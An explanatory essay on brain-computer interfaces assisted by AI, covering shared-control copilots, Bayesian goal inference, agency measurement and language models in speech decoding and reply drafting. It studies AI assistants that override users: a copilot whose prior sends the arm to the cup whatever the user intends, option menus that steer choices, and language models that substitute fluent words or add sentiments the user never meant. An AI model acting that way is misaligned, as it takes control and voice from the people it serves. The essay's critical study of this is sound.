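Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch can make a person feel pressure or tingling in a specific part of the hand. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm through an implant. When the researchers added sensations of what the robot hand was touching, his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2 seconds. In 2025, Giacomo Valle and colleagues used patterns of stimulation across several electrodes to make people with paralysis feel edges, simple shapes and movement across the skin.

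A sensation could also stand for something other than touch. Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes showed in 2015 that monkeys could learn an unfamiliar stimulation code for the direction and distance of a target they couldn't see. A person could presumably learn a few such codes too, perhaps one that meant "the agent is waiting for you", though a vibrating phone can already signal that without surgery.

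Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, small points of light at particular places in the visual field. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues implanted 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind volunteer for six months and reported in 2021 that she could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues reported tracing letter shapes by stimulating electrodes one after another, as if drawing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. If the whole alphabet worked at that speed, which the experiment did not establish, a reader would manage about 17 words a minute and need almost an hour for a 1,000-word document. Listening to the same document at a normal narration speed of 160 words a minute takes just over six minutes.

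Implants in the eye have had better results recently. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial of PRIMA, a 378-pixel chip that sits under the retina and receives images from camera glasses. Of the 32 people with advanced macular degeneration whom they assessed after a year, 26 had a clinically meaningful gain in visual acuity, and 27 said they used the device at home to read numbers or words. Zheng and Meister's 2024 judgment that retinal implants had been altogether unsuccessful, with every recipient still legally blind, is now too harsh. But PRIMA sends only an image of the text, so the wearer still has to read it.

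None of these trials comes close to putting a document or a plan into someone's head. That would require knowing which pattern of stimulation produces a thought such as "cancel the appointment if the taxi is late", and nobody does. Jiang argues that skills such as playing the piano can't be downloaded, because they depend on long practice with a particular pair of hands, but leaves open whether factual knowledge could be.

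### Four options out of 200

For now, an assistant has to select what to show the user, which gives it a large share of the control. Suppose it can take 200 different actions and lets the user choose freely among only four of them. If all 200 are equally likely beforehand, picking one takes 7.6 bits of information. The user supplies 2 of those bits by choosing among the four, and the assistant supplies the other 5.6 by choosing which four to offer.

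With the taxi, the options might be a car at 2:30, a car at 2:45, a lift from her brother, or cancelling the appointment. If she would rather ask the hospital for a video call and that isn't on the list, she will probably choose the option she dislikes least, and the log will record it as her decision. An assistant that learns from the log will have no evidence that she ever wants video calls.

A fifth option, "something else", would let her reject the whole list. A perfect selection then requires 2.3 bits instead of 2, which seems a small increase. Deciding what that option should open is harder. Nested menus with four items at each level can reach 256 actions in four selections, enough to cover all 200. But on an interface with 90% accuracy, all four selections are correct only about 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the single choice from the short list. People who find selections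 tiring or unreliable will therefore have a strong reason to accept what the assistant offers first.

The order of the options also matters, especially for someone who controls the computer with a click. If a highlight moves down the list one item a second, the eighth item takes eight times as long to reach as the first. An assistant that always puts the action it ranks highest at the top therefore makes the alternatives slower to select, even though they all remain available.

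Paradromics says that AI copilots often reduce users' agency. The company has an interest in that argument, but short menus support it because they limit the user's choices. More electrodes would help to the extent that they make extra selections quick and reliable, because the user could then more easily look beyond the first four options.

### What a supervisor needs to see

To supervise an agent, a user has to know what the display leaves out, how sure the system is and what will happen next. What the display leaves out is probably the least studied of these. A line such as "4 of 200 actions shown, chosen from your past bookings" would at least show the user that alternatives exist and why these four appeared. We don't yet know whether people would act on it.

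Displays of uncertainty are better supported by evidence, though it comes from people without BCIs. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. In a 2013 driving-simulator study by Tove Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw a display of the automated car's uncertainty took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

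An agent that takes orders from a BCI may receive the wrong words or make a bad plan, and a single confidence score would not show the user which is more likely. If the decoded name could be either "Maren" or "Karen", the display should show both so the user can choose with a single selection. Chen and colleagues propose that agents state their confidence and ask when an instruction is ambiguous. They also acknowledge the counterargument that constant checking is tiring and makes people supervise a device that was meant to make life easier.

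Reading speed also limits how well a display can show what happens next. If an agent takes 40 steps and describes each in 12 words, the user needs two minutes to read them, and the agent may have finished by then. A practical display would pause at steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages, and list the rest for later. Bovo and colleagues raise the related question of how many agents one person can supervise at once, but don't answer it.

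Even when people have time to read a plan, they may not judge it well. Gaole He and colleagues (2025) gave 248 people an AI agent for everyday tasks that showed them its plan before acting. The agent did well when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out, but participants readily trusted plans that only looked plausible.

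## When AI helps steer a cursor or robot arm, how much of the control is the user's?

A menu limits control by leaving options out, whereas a copilot can limit it by adding its own input to a movement the user has already begun. The user's decoded signal and the machine's plan then determine the action together. Engineers call this shared control, or shared autonomy.

The division of control between user and AI varies widely. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a range from sensors that only inform the user to semi-autonomous machines. Common uses are emergency stops and obstacle avoidance. A wheelchair that stops before hitting a wall completely overrides its user for a moment, and few users would mind. A robot arm reaching for the wrong object is harder to accept, and the user may not know whether the decoder or the AI copilot made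 the mistake.

### Blending two commands

The simplest copilot mixes two commands in fixed proportions:

u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_AI

Here u_user is the velocity the decoder reads from the brain, u_AI is the velocity the copilot would choose, and u is the velocity of the cursor or arm. The weight α is the copilot's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose a phone lies to the left of a robot arm and a cup to the right. Let −1 be full speed left and +1 be full speed right. The user steers toward the phone at full speed, but the copilot misidentifies the target and steers toward the cup at full speed. The formula then reduces to u = 2α − 1. At α = 0.3, the arm moves left at 40% of full speed, so the user still reaches the phone, but more slowly. At α = 0.5, the arm doesn't move. At α = 0.7, it moves right at 40% of full speed, even though the user is steering fully left.

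If the user and the copilot had both steered for the phone, u would have been −1 at every value of α, and a copilot with 90% of the weight would have felt like an excellent BCI. The weight affects u only when the two disagree, so a high score on tasks where they nearly always agree is poor evidence of whose command would prevail when they don't.

The copilot's share of the control depends on the strength of each command as well as on α. Opposing commands cancel at α = 1/2 only when they are equally strong, and a decoder working from a noisy signal often produces a weak one. If the user's "left" comes out at half strength and the copilot's command toward the cup is at full strength, the arm stops at α = 1/3 and goes to the cup at any higher value. An engineer who sets α to 0.4 may believe the user has most of the control, but the arm would still go to the cup.

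In two dimensions, blending conflicting commands can also produce a movement that matches neither. If the user steers straight ahead, the copilot steers right and α is 0.5, the arm moves diagonally at 71% of full speed and may hit anything between the two objects.

A user who sees the arm drifting towards the cup will steer harder towards the phone, and such corrections rescue many BCI movements. But at α = 0.7 the user's strongest possible command contributes 0.3 against the copilot's 0.7, so persistence helps only if the copilot treats it as evidence that it has the wrong goal. A copilot that infers the goal from the arm's path is also relying on movement it partly produced itself. The more it pushes towards the cup, the more the path looks like that of someone who wants the cup. Engineers can avoid this loop by having the copilot infer the goal from the decoded command alone.

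### The cup and the phone

Many copilots estimate the user's goal before they decide how to help. They combine what the brain signal suggests with a prior, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) · P(goal)

The middle term is how likely the recorded signal would be if the user had a given goal. The last term is the prior, which might come from the time of day or from what the user has reached for before.

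Suppose the prior gives the cup a probability of 0.8 and the phone 0.2, and the signal is three times as likely if the user wants the phone than if they want the cup. The cup scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the phone 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Dividing each by the total of 1.4 gives the cup 0.57 and the phone 0.43, so the arm goes to the cup. For the arm to go to the phone, the user's signal would have to favour it by more than four to one.

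This is sound statistics, but it can leave the user with no control. Suppose the user wants the cup 80% of the time and the phone otherwise, and the decoder's one reading per reach is right 75% of the time. Without the prior, the arm fetches the right object in 75% of reaches, whichever one the user wants. With the prior, the arm goes to the cup every time, whatever the brain signal, because a reading that favors the phone by three to one can't outweigh a prior that favors the cup by four to one. Overall accuracy rises to 80%, but accuracy when the user wants the phone falls to zero.

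Waiting for a second, independent reading gives the user back some control. If both readings favour the phone, the evidence for it is nine to one and its probability rises to 0.69. The arm now gets the phone in 56% of the reaches where the user wants it and the cup in 94% of the reaches where the user wants that, so it is right 86% of the time overall. With real brain signals the gain is often smaller, because whatever distorted the first reading often distorts the next.

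The copilot can also weigh how bad each mistake would be, rather than always choosing the likelier object. If the user wants the phone to call for help, fetching the cup by mistake is much worse than the reverse. If that error counts as five times as bad, fetching the cup has an expected loss of 0.43 × 5 = 2.15 and fetching the phone has an expected loss of 0.57, so the arm should reach for the phone. In most designs, though, someone other than the user will choose the factor of five.

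A system can use both methods at once, inferring a goal and then blending in a push towards it. If the copilot sets α to 0.57, its confidence that the cup is the goal, and both commands are at full strength, the arm moves towards the cup at 14% of full speed. This would probably feel to the user like a sluggish decoder.

### The UCLA copilots

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the best-known test of copilots with a BCI in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The university's account, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025), describes four participants who wore EEG caps: three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down.

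The decoder had two parts, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration*. A convolutional neural network, which learns to recognize patterns in a signal, extracted features from the EEG. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, then turned those features into movement by combining each noisy new measurement with a prediction from the moment before. The team kept adjusting the decoder's parameters during use because a person's EEG drifts.

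AI supplemented the decoder differently in the cursor and robot arm tasks. In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets on a screen and hold the cursor on each for at least half a second. An AI copilot inferred where they were heading and helped guide the cursor there. In the arm task, they had to move four blocks on a table to designated positions. A camera-based system observed the decoded movements, inferred what the participant intended and helped position the blocks. UCLA stresses that the AI worked from intended actions, not eye movements. This matters with EEG because eye movements produce electrical signals that a decoder can mistake for brain activity.

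With the copilot, the participants without impairments hit targets at 2.1 times their unassisted rate, and the paralysed man hit them at 3.9 times his. He could not complete the block task without the copilot, but with it he finished in about six and a half minutes. His success rate was 93%, according to the same review.

Those are large effects from a very small study. Eduardo Fernández, whose team implanted a device in a blind volunteer's visual cortex, calls it a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. He notes that it had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life. He also says the AI reduces the user's mental load "without taking control away from the user". The speed and success figures can't establish that, because a copilot could also be fast without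 following the user's signals.

### A copilot with nobody steering

A direct way to measure the user's share of control is to run the copilot on random brain signals, or on none, and count how often it still succeeds. UCLA's account and the review's description of the study both compare performance with and without the copilot, which shows how much the copilot helps the user. Neither mentions a run with random or absent input, which would show how much the user contributes beyond what the copilot can do alone.

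Take a copilot that succeeds in 90% of trials with a real user. If it succeeds in 25% on random input, the user is plainly responsible for most of the result. If it succeeds in 80% on random input, the user hardly matters. One simple measure divides the improvement over random input by the largest improvement possible:

(S_real − S_random) / (1 − S_random)

This gives 0.87 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. For the copilot that always fetches the cup, it gives zero, since random input does just as well.

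The layout of a task affects how much a copilot could do alone. With eight targets, software that picked one at random and stayed there would be right one time in eight. But if choosing a wrong target only wasted time, software that visited all eight would eventually hit the right one, and its success rate would make it look skilful. The block task is more reassuring. If each block had its own assigned place and the software didn't know which, a copilot working alone would put one of the four blocks in the right place on average, and all four in only one attempt out of 24. A rate of 93% would then be hard to explain without a good deal of information from the participant. If the software did know the assignments, the same rate would be much weaker evidence of the participant's control.

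A "random" signal can also mean several things. Pure noise is easy to outperform because it looks nothing like the signal from a person steering. A recording of the same user aiming at a different target is a fairer test, since it has all the properties of a real signal except the right intention. Switching the signal off shows what the copilot does by default, which matters if the user's electrode cap slips.

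In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes the converse experiment, which changes the assistance while keeping the decoded signal the same. Researchers could use one set of decoded signals to compare the decoder alone, the decoder with assistance, and the decoder with assistance that takes uncertainty into account. Any difference in the results must come from the assistance. The paper is a perspective with no new data, but it gives a good reason for the test. If the copilot dominates a robot arm's path to its target, the task score can rise even though the user has less control.

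A recorded user can't react to what the copilot does, and reacting is a large part of steering. Researchers therefore also need live trials in which the user's goal is likely to differ from the copilot's prediction. In every fifth trial, say, they could ask participants to reach for the object the copilot rates least likely. They could then report those trials separately. A copilot that always reaches for the cup would score zero on them.

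### Three levels of autonomy in a simulated kitchen

Most studies of assistive robots test a single level of assistance, so they can't show what users gain or lose as it rises. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each controlled one robot, and both partners needed the right food and drink on the table within ten minutes. One robot could fetch only food and the other only drinks, so in the two less automated conditions the partners had to borrow each other's robots.

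In "assisted teleoperation", participants drove the robot by looking at direction zones on the screen, selected objects by gaze, and chose between two actions by imagining a movement, which the system decoded from EEG. "Shared autonomy" worked the same way, except that participants looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. In "full automation", they picked a meal and a drink through EEG and the robot did everything else. In all three modes, they could cancel an EEG choice by clenching their jaw, which switched the system to the other option.

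| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average interaction time | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which they rated easier to use and much less work. It failed five times, never because time ran out, which suggests that participants got the wrong food or drink in those trials. Success rates for shared autonomy and full automation did not differ statistically significantly, so the table doesn't show that either is more reliable.

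The EEG decoder was right only 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would give 50%. Under full automation, a pair had to make four choices, a meal and a drink each. At 59% accuracy, all four would be right in about 12% of trials, but 10 of the 15 pairs succeeded. The live system required three matching readings in a row, which may have improved its accuracy, but the jaw clench used to reject an option more likely explains the difference. Software recognised the clench 96% of the time, and with only two options, rejecting the wrong one selects the right one. A participant could therefore have made the choices almost entirely with the jaw. Success might have changed very little if the researchers had replaced the EEG with coin flips, and a random-input test would show this. Someone with advanced ALS may not be able to clench their jaw.

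Douglas and colleagues warn that their findings are specific to the devices they tested. People selected objects with reliable gaze tracking under shared autonomy but with unreliable EEG under full automation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of input quality. A fully automated robot controlled by gaze might have performed best on every measure.

The results on agency are weaker than later summaries suggest. Participants filled in a questionnaire on how far they felt in control. The level of autonomy had a just-significant overall effect on positive feelings of control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The closest to significance was a tendency to feel more in control under shared autonomy than under full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't vary with the level of autonomy. Nagarajan cites this study as showing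 that shared autonomy can better preserve the user's agency, and the paper's own introduction reports a significantly lower sense of agency for assisted teleoperation, but the pairwise tests support neither claim.

Other studies have found a preference for control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which a high degree of autonomy outperformed direct control through a BCI, but users still wanted more control. The two results are compatible. A healthy volunteer who spends one session fetching virtual pasta has little reason to care who controls the robot, but someone who depends on it at every meal, and already has other people deciding most things for them, may care a great deal. Douglas and colleagues asked their participants what a person with a motor disability would prefer, but the participants could only guess.

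### How researchers measure the feeling of control

Sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who caused an action. The obvious way to measure it is to ask users, as in the kitchen study. Questionnaires are easy to run and capture what people can describe about the feeling. But people also tend to take credit for successes and blame the machine for failures, so their answers partly reflect how well the task went.

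A common indirect measure of the sense of agency relies on how people perceive time. In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, then judge when each event happened. When people pressed voluntarily, they judged the press to be later and the tone earlier than they really were, an effect called intentional binding. When the researchers made the finger twitch by stimulating the brain magnetically, people judged the two events to be further apart than they were. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that people supervising a simulated aircraft showed less binding as the autopilot did more. But Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2019 that a similar effect can occur without any intentional action, so binding may partly measure the belief that one event caused another.

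With an implant, researchers can separate a movement command from its result, which is nearly impossible in an intact arm. Andrea Serino and colleagues did this in "Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces" (2022) with a man who had tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) and electrodes in his motor cortex. The system decoded the hand movement he was attempting and could produce it by stimulating his forearm muscles, while a virtual hand on a screen also showed a movement. The team could make what he saw and what he felt match or conflict with the decoded command, and then asked whether he had been in control. He felt more in control when the feedback matched.

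They also found that activity in his motor cortex, the region that supplies the commands, carried information about whether he felt in control, and that these signals affected how well the decoder worked. This has been found in only one man so far, but if it holds for other people, a copilot that produces a movement the user didn't want may also disturb the signal for the next one.

In a later experiment from the same group, published in 2025, Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues also worked with a person with tetraplegia whose motor-cortex implant drove real hand movements. They could manipulate the intention, the movement and its effect separately, and found that the participant perceived intending and moving as closer together in time than they were. This extends the timing method to BCI actions, though again in a single person.

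### When the feeling is wrong

People can feel in control of something they didn't do. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley showed this in 1999 with a computer mouse. A participant and a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, moved a cursor together over a screen full of small objects and stopped about every half minute. On some trials the partner forced the stop. If the participant had heard the object's name through headphones just before, and so already had it in mind, they were more inclined to say that they had meant to stop there.

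A good copilot creates the same conditions. The user thinks of the cup, the arm goes to it, and the user can't tell that it would have gone there anyway. In 2015 Nathan Evans and colleagues studied healthy people who moved a cursor by EEG and found that their sense of agency depended mainly on what they saw the cursor do. Someone using the arm that always goes to the cup would therefore probably feel in control four times out of five.

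A user can also have control without feeling it. In Serino's experiment, even when the decoder read the participant's command correctly, the team could lower his sense of control by showing him a different movement. Delay can have the same effect. Goal selection probably makes such cases more common, because a user who selects a cup as the target completely determines the outcome but may still feel like a spectator if the arm takes a route she would never have chosen. If designers make the arm imitate her movements more closely, she will feel better about it but gain no control over where it goes.

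A questionnaire therefore can't replace a random-input test, or the other way round. Someone who controls the arm but doesn't feel it may stop using it, while someone who feels in control of an arm that ignores them has no reason to complain and will go on answering for what it does. (Who should answer legally is a separate question.)

### The case for strong assistance

Without a powerful copilot, some people would have no movement at all. Authority over every movement is also worth little to a person who can't use it to get a cup of water. The paralysed man in the UCLA study had full authority over the robot arm when he worked without the copilot, but he couldn't complete the task. In the kitchen, the pairs with the most direct control succeeded twice in 15 attempts.

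Nagarajan worries about excessive assistance but accepts that fast, extensive help reduces fatigue, compensates for weak signals and makes home use more feasible, and that some users may choose speed over fine control. In the kitchen study, full automation cut the average interaction time from about four minutes to 17 seconds. Users who have to concentrate hard to produce a usable signal could use the time saved for something else. Rehabilitation is an exception because patients trying to recover a movement need to make the effort themselves and learn from their errors.

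However, the paralysed man's result shows only that he needed help with the arm, not that he needed as much as he got. Researchers could find out how much help is needed by raising the assistance in steps and recording, at each step, the success rate and how often the user reaches an unlikely goal. Some users could also have an implant instead of relying on a weak scalp signal. An implant with a better signal would need less help from a copilot, but it requires surgery.

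Strong assistance can be worth having even when it favours one goal. Suppose a user without assistance succeeds in 10% of attempts to get a cup and 10% of attempts to get a phone. A copilot biased towards the cup raises these rates to 95% and 40%, so the user can get either object far more often than before. A copilot that always goes for the cup raises the cup rate to 100% and lowers the phone rate to zero. If the user wants the cup 80% of the time, the two copilots have similar overall success rates, 84% and 80%. Only separate figures for each goal show that the second copilot has made it impossible for the user to get the phone.

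## When AI helps produce words, are they still the user's own?

The arm that always fetched the cup was right more often because it ignored unusual requests. A language model can make a similar mistake by replacing an unusual word with a common one, as when it turned "Maren" into "Karen". Such mistakes matter more in speech than in cursor control because listeners take a sentence as evidence of what the speaker thinks, and they rarely read a cursor's movement that way.

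### Choosing between two sentences

Much of the evidence comes from Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who used a speech BCI at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of language modelling after the phoneme decoder. An n-gram model, which records how often short runs of words occur, helps produce a list of candidate sentences, and a large language model then rescores them.

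Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, gives the formula that an earlier version of the pipeline uses to rank candidates before the large language model scores them:

score(h) = λ·a(h) + g(h)

Here a(h) is how well sentence h fits the brain signal, g(h) is how common its word sequences are, and λ is the weight on the brain signal. Both scores are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the probabilities, as with the cup and the phone. The pipeline sets λ to 0.3. Speech engineers commonly reduce the signal's weight like this because neighbouring moments overlap, so the same evidence would otherwise be counted several times.

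Suppose a user attempts to say "I want to be buried in my garden". People make "b" and "m" by closing the lips, and Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, found that their decoder tended to confuse sounds that people articulate similarly. With invented scores, the two leading candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | Fit to the signal, a | Language score, g | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 |
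|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... buried in my garden" | −20 | −32 | −38.0 | −52 |
| "... married in my garden" | −24 | −29 | −36.2 | −53 |

The signal scores "buried" 4 points higher than "married", or about 55 to 1. The n-gram model scores "married" 3 points higher, or about 20 to 1. But multiplying the signal's score by λ = 0.3 cuts its lead to 1.2 points, so the screen shows "I want to be married in my garden". The correct sentence, with "buried", wins only if λ is above 0.75.

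Raising λ for every sentence would correct this one but let more noise into others. Cinà found that the best λ was 0.40 and 0.45 with two general-purpose language models as rescorers, and at those values "married" would still rank first. With Jev, a commercial model trained to pick one answer from a list, the best λ was 2.0, but Jev's own ranking then carried three-quarters of the weight in the final choice. Jev's instructions were to pick the most fluent, natural sentence. Cinà acknowledges that this could favour fluency over correctness, but reports that when the true sentence and the most fluent one differed, Jev picked the true one more often. He tested only one wording of the instructions.

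Harrell's published transcripts include both visible and invisible errors. He rated "very decision because you will see so many jokes" as mostly correct, and readers can see that something went wrong. He gave the same rating to "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which is grammatical, so readers can't tell which words he didn't say.

### Error rates with and without the language model

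Willett and colleagues worked with a woman whose ALS had made her speech unintelligible. Without a language model, their decoder got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were independent, it would get a four-phoneme word entirely right only 42% of the time. With an n-gram model, the word error rate was 23.8%, and a better language model applied later to the same recordings lowered it to 17.4%. When the researchers limited her to 50 words, the word error rate fell to 9.1%, even though the phoneme error rate was slightly higher, at 21.4%. The improvement came from having fewer words to choose from, not from reading her brain activity any better. Sean Metzger and colleagues, in Edward Chang's group, reported their 25% word error rate the same year.

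The best peer-reviewed result is now far better. Card and colleagues report that Harrell reached 99.2% word accuracy when copying sentences from a screen. In earlier tests, he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, and reached 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. These figures are for the whole system, including its language models.

The newest comparisons of how much the language model contributes are preprints. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) measured the effect of generating several candidate sentences and rescoring them. It found that language-model scores alone were not enough to choose well; the candidates also had to stay close to the neural evidence. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) used recordings from outside the skull and a vocabulary of 92 words.

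| Study | Words wrong with less language help | Words wrong with more | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 23.8% | 17.4% | a better language model, applied afterwards |
| *Decoding the decoder* | 25.6% | 19.4% | candidate sentences and rescoring |
| Cinà | 8.1% | 6.9–7.8% | rescoring, on top of an n-gram model |
| *Removing Timing Shortcuts* | about 74% | about 37% | a large language model added to a weak signal |

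Cinà's numbers come from Harrell's recordings, and the gain is small partly because the baseline already includes an n-gram model. Rescoring also can only choose from the sentences on the list, and the correct one was missing 11% of the time. In the non-invasive study, the language model without the brain signal did about as badly as the brain signal without the language model, so the combined result needed both. This control is similar to the random-input test for copilots.

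The output of systems with no separate language model is still hard to read. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a character error rate of 23.8%. Willett's figure is also 23.8%, but it counts wrong words, and a single wrong character can make a whole word wrong.

Tests in which users copy sentences also make a speech BCI look better than it is in conversation. At home, Harrell produced 183,060 sentences over 19 months, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53.3% as completely correct, corrected another 12.9%, and left 26.1% (nearly 48,000 sentences) as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. His ratings also affect later decoding, because the system trains on sentences he has confirmed as correct, including any fluent mistakes he approves.

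### From one word to a whole answer

Decoding is only the first place where a model can add words. He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, note that language models raise the question of "who said what". The answer depends on the kind of help:

| Kind of help | The user supplies | The model supplies |
|---|---|---|
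| Correcting a word | an attempt at every word | the choice between similar words |
| Completing a sentence | the opening, and a yes | the remaining words |
| Offering replies | a choice from a list | the ideas and the wording |
| Writing a full answer from notes | the main points, and approval | the sentences, the tone and any added detail |
| Speaking in a cloned voice | the text or approval of it, and old recordings | the sound of the voice |

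Each of the first four kinds of help usually adds more words than the one before, but not always more ideas. Someone who writes careful notes may supply everything important in a long answer, while someone who picks a five-word reply from a list may contribute only the choice. A cloned voice adds no words, but it makes the other kinds of help harder to notice because the model's ideas are spoken in the user's voice.

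Even correcting a word assumes that the user was trying to speak. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) reports that hearing speech can falsely activate a speech BCI. If a system decoded a visitor's remark and a language model corrected it, they would produce a fluent sentence that the user never tried to say.

### Bradford Smith's replies

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used several of these kinds of help. He has ALS and can't speak. He types by moving a cursor with his implant, instead of having his words decoded from attempted speech, and uses Grok only afterwards.

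In 2025 Smith announced on X that he was typing with his brain and invited questions. Tangermann quotes one answer in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*. It compares Smith's early cursor to a "drunk mouse" and contains several of the long dashes common in chatbot prose. Smith told MIT Technology Review, which first reported his use of Grok, that he had given the chatbot text to turn into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

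The magazine was concerned that such help blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told it that combining a BCI with AI could make communication much faster, but that "there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy". Accuracy here has to mean more than correct spelling, because a reply can be free of errors and still make a point that Smith wouldn't have made.

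Smith has also used a Neuralink chat application that listens to a conversation and uses Grok 3 to generate options for him to say in a clone of his old voice, as he explains in CIOTechOutlook. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the option that suggested a bouquet of carrots. He called it "a creative and funny idea" and was open about where it came from. His contribution was to judge that the model's joke was funny and right for this friend. He says the application isn't perfect but "keeps me in the conversation". That is a strong argument for it, because a person who needs two minutes to type a joke will usually finish after the conversation has moved on.

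In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) describe a conflict between authenticity and coherence. A system can convey what the user meant, imperfections included, or produce a polished version that may distort it. They suggest training models on the user's own writing to preserve the user's phrasing and humour. This would make the text sound more like the user without ensuring that it expressed the user's ideas. Friends could even become more likely to accept an idea the user never meant to express, because the wording would sound familiar.

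### Is approval enough?

Smith's statement fits a familiar view of authorship, that people own the words they endorse. We hold executives to the letters they sign and presidents to the speeches they deliver, even when someone else wrote them. On the rival view, the content must come from the speaker. A helper may fix the grammar or find a better word, but an opinion the helper adds doesn't become the speaker's just because she accepts it.

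Suppose a woman's sister asks whether to visit on Sunday. The woman selects "yes", and her assistant drafts sixty words, including "it's been lonely here lately". She hadn't meant to say that, but rewriting the message would take ten minutes, so she approves it.

If endorsement is enough, the whole message is hers, including the part about loneliness. That seems right for the invitation, since she meant it and her sister may buy a train ticket because of it, but it is much less convincing for the loneliness. An executive can easily send back a letter she dislikes, so her signature is good evidence that she accepts what it says. The woman's approval shows only that she preferred the draft to ten minutes of work.

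A user's approval of an AI draft is stronger evidence that they agree with it when the interface lets them write their own message quickly. Harrell could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, so a sixty-word message took him nearly ten minutes. At the 56 words a minute he averaged with the BCI, the same message takes just over one minute. We therefore have better reason to think he agrees with a draft if he approves it while using the BCI.

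The view that content must originate with the speaker handles the loneliness better, since the "yes" is hers and the rest is not. But if she had read the line and thought it was exactly what she'd been unable to put into words, this view would still deny that it was hers. People often adopt other people's words, from greeting cards to a friend's advice on how to apologise. The view would also hold her to a standard that nobody applies to a healthy person who taps a suggested reply on a phone.

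Whether the user endorses the words is a better test than where they came from, if she has read them and can easily change them. Suppose the assistant drafts an invitation that also says she is lonely. A control for deleting a single sentence would let her remove the loneliness and keep the invitation in one or two selections. The source of the words still matters when someone relies on them to learn what the user thinks, such as a doctor asking about her mood or a lawyer drafting her will. In those cases the assistant should add no content, even if she would approve it.

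Whether AI help misleads readers also depends on what they expect. Speechwriters mislead few people because audiences know they exist, but people who had just read that Smith was typing with his brain could easily have assumed that he wrote every sentence of his replies himself. A short note that Grok had helped draft them would have prevented that misunderstanding.

Nagarajan proposes asking users after each output whether they regard it as theirs, and predicts that more AI help with weak signals could speed up communication but make users less likely to say yes. Nobody has yet tested this. A study should also record how long a correction would have taken, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether users accepted an output because they agreed with it or because correcting it was too slow.

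### Voice without text

Some researchers avoid fluent substitutions by skipping text. Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, turned brain signals from a man with ALS directly into sound, which he heard as he attempted to speak. Text loses the rise and fall of a voice, and a system with a fixed vocabulary can't produce words outside it. According to Scientific American, this system could produce "hmm", "aah" and made-up words, in a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own voice in old interviews.

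The tradeoff was less intelligible speech. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports that listeners matched every recording correctly when they had six possible sentences to choose from, but got 43.75% of the words wrong without the list. The list helped listeners in the way a language model helps a decoder, by ruling out nearly everything the man might have said. In ordinary conversation, listeners have to narrow the possibilities themselves, using what they know about the speaker and the subject. They can also guess wrong, but they can hear that a word was unclear and ask the speaker to repeat it.

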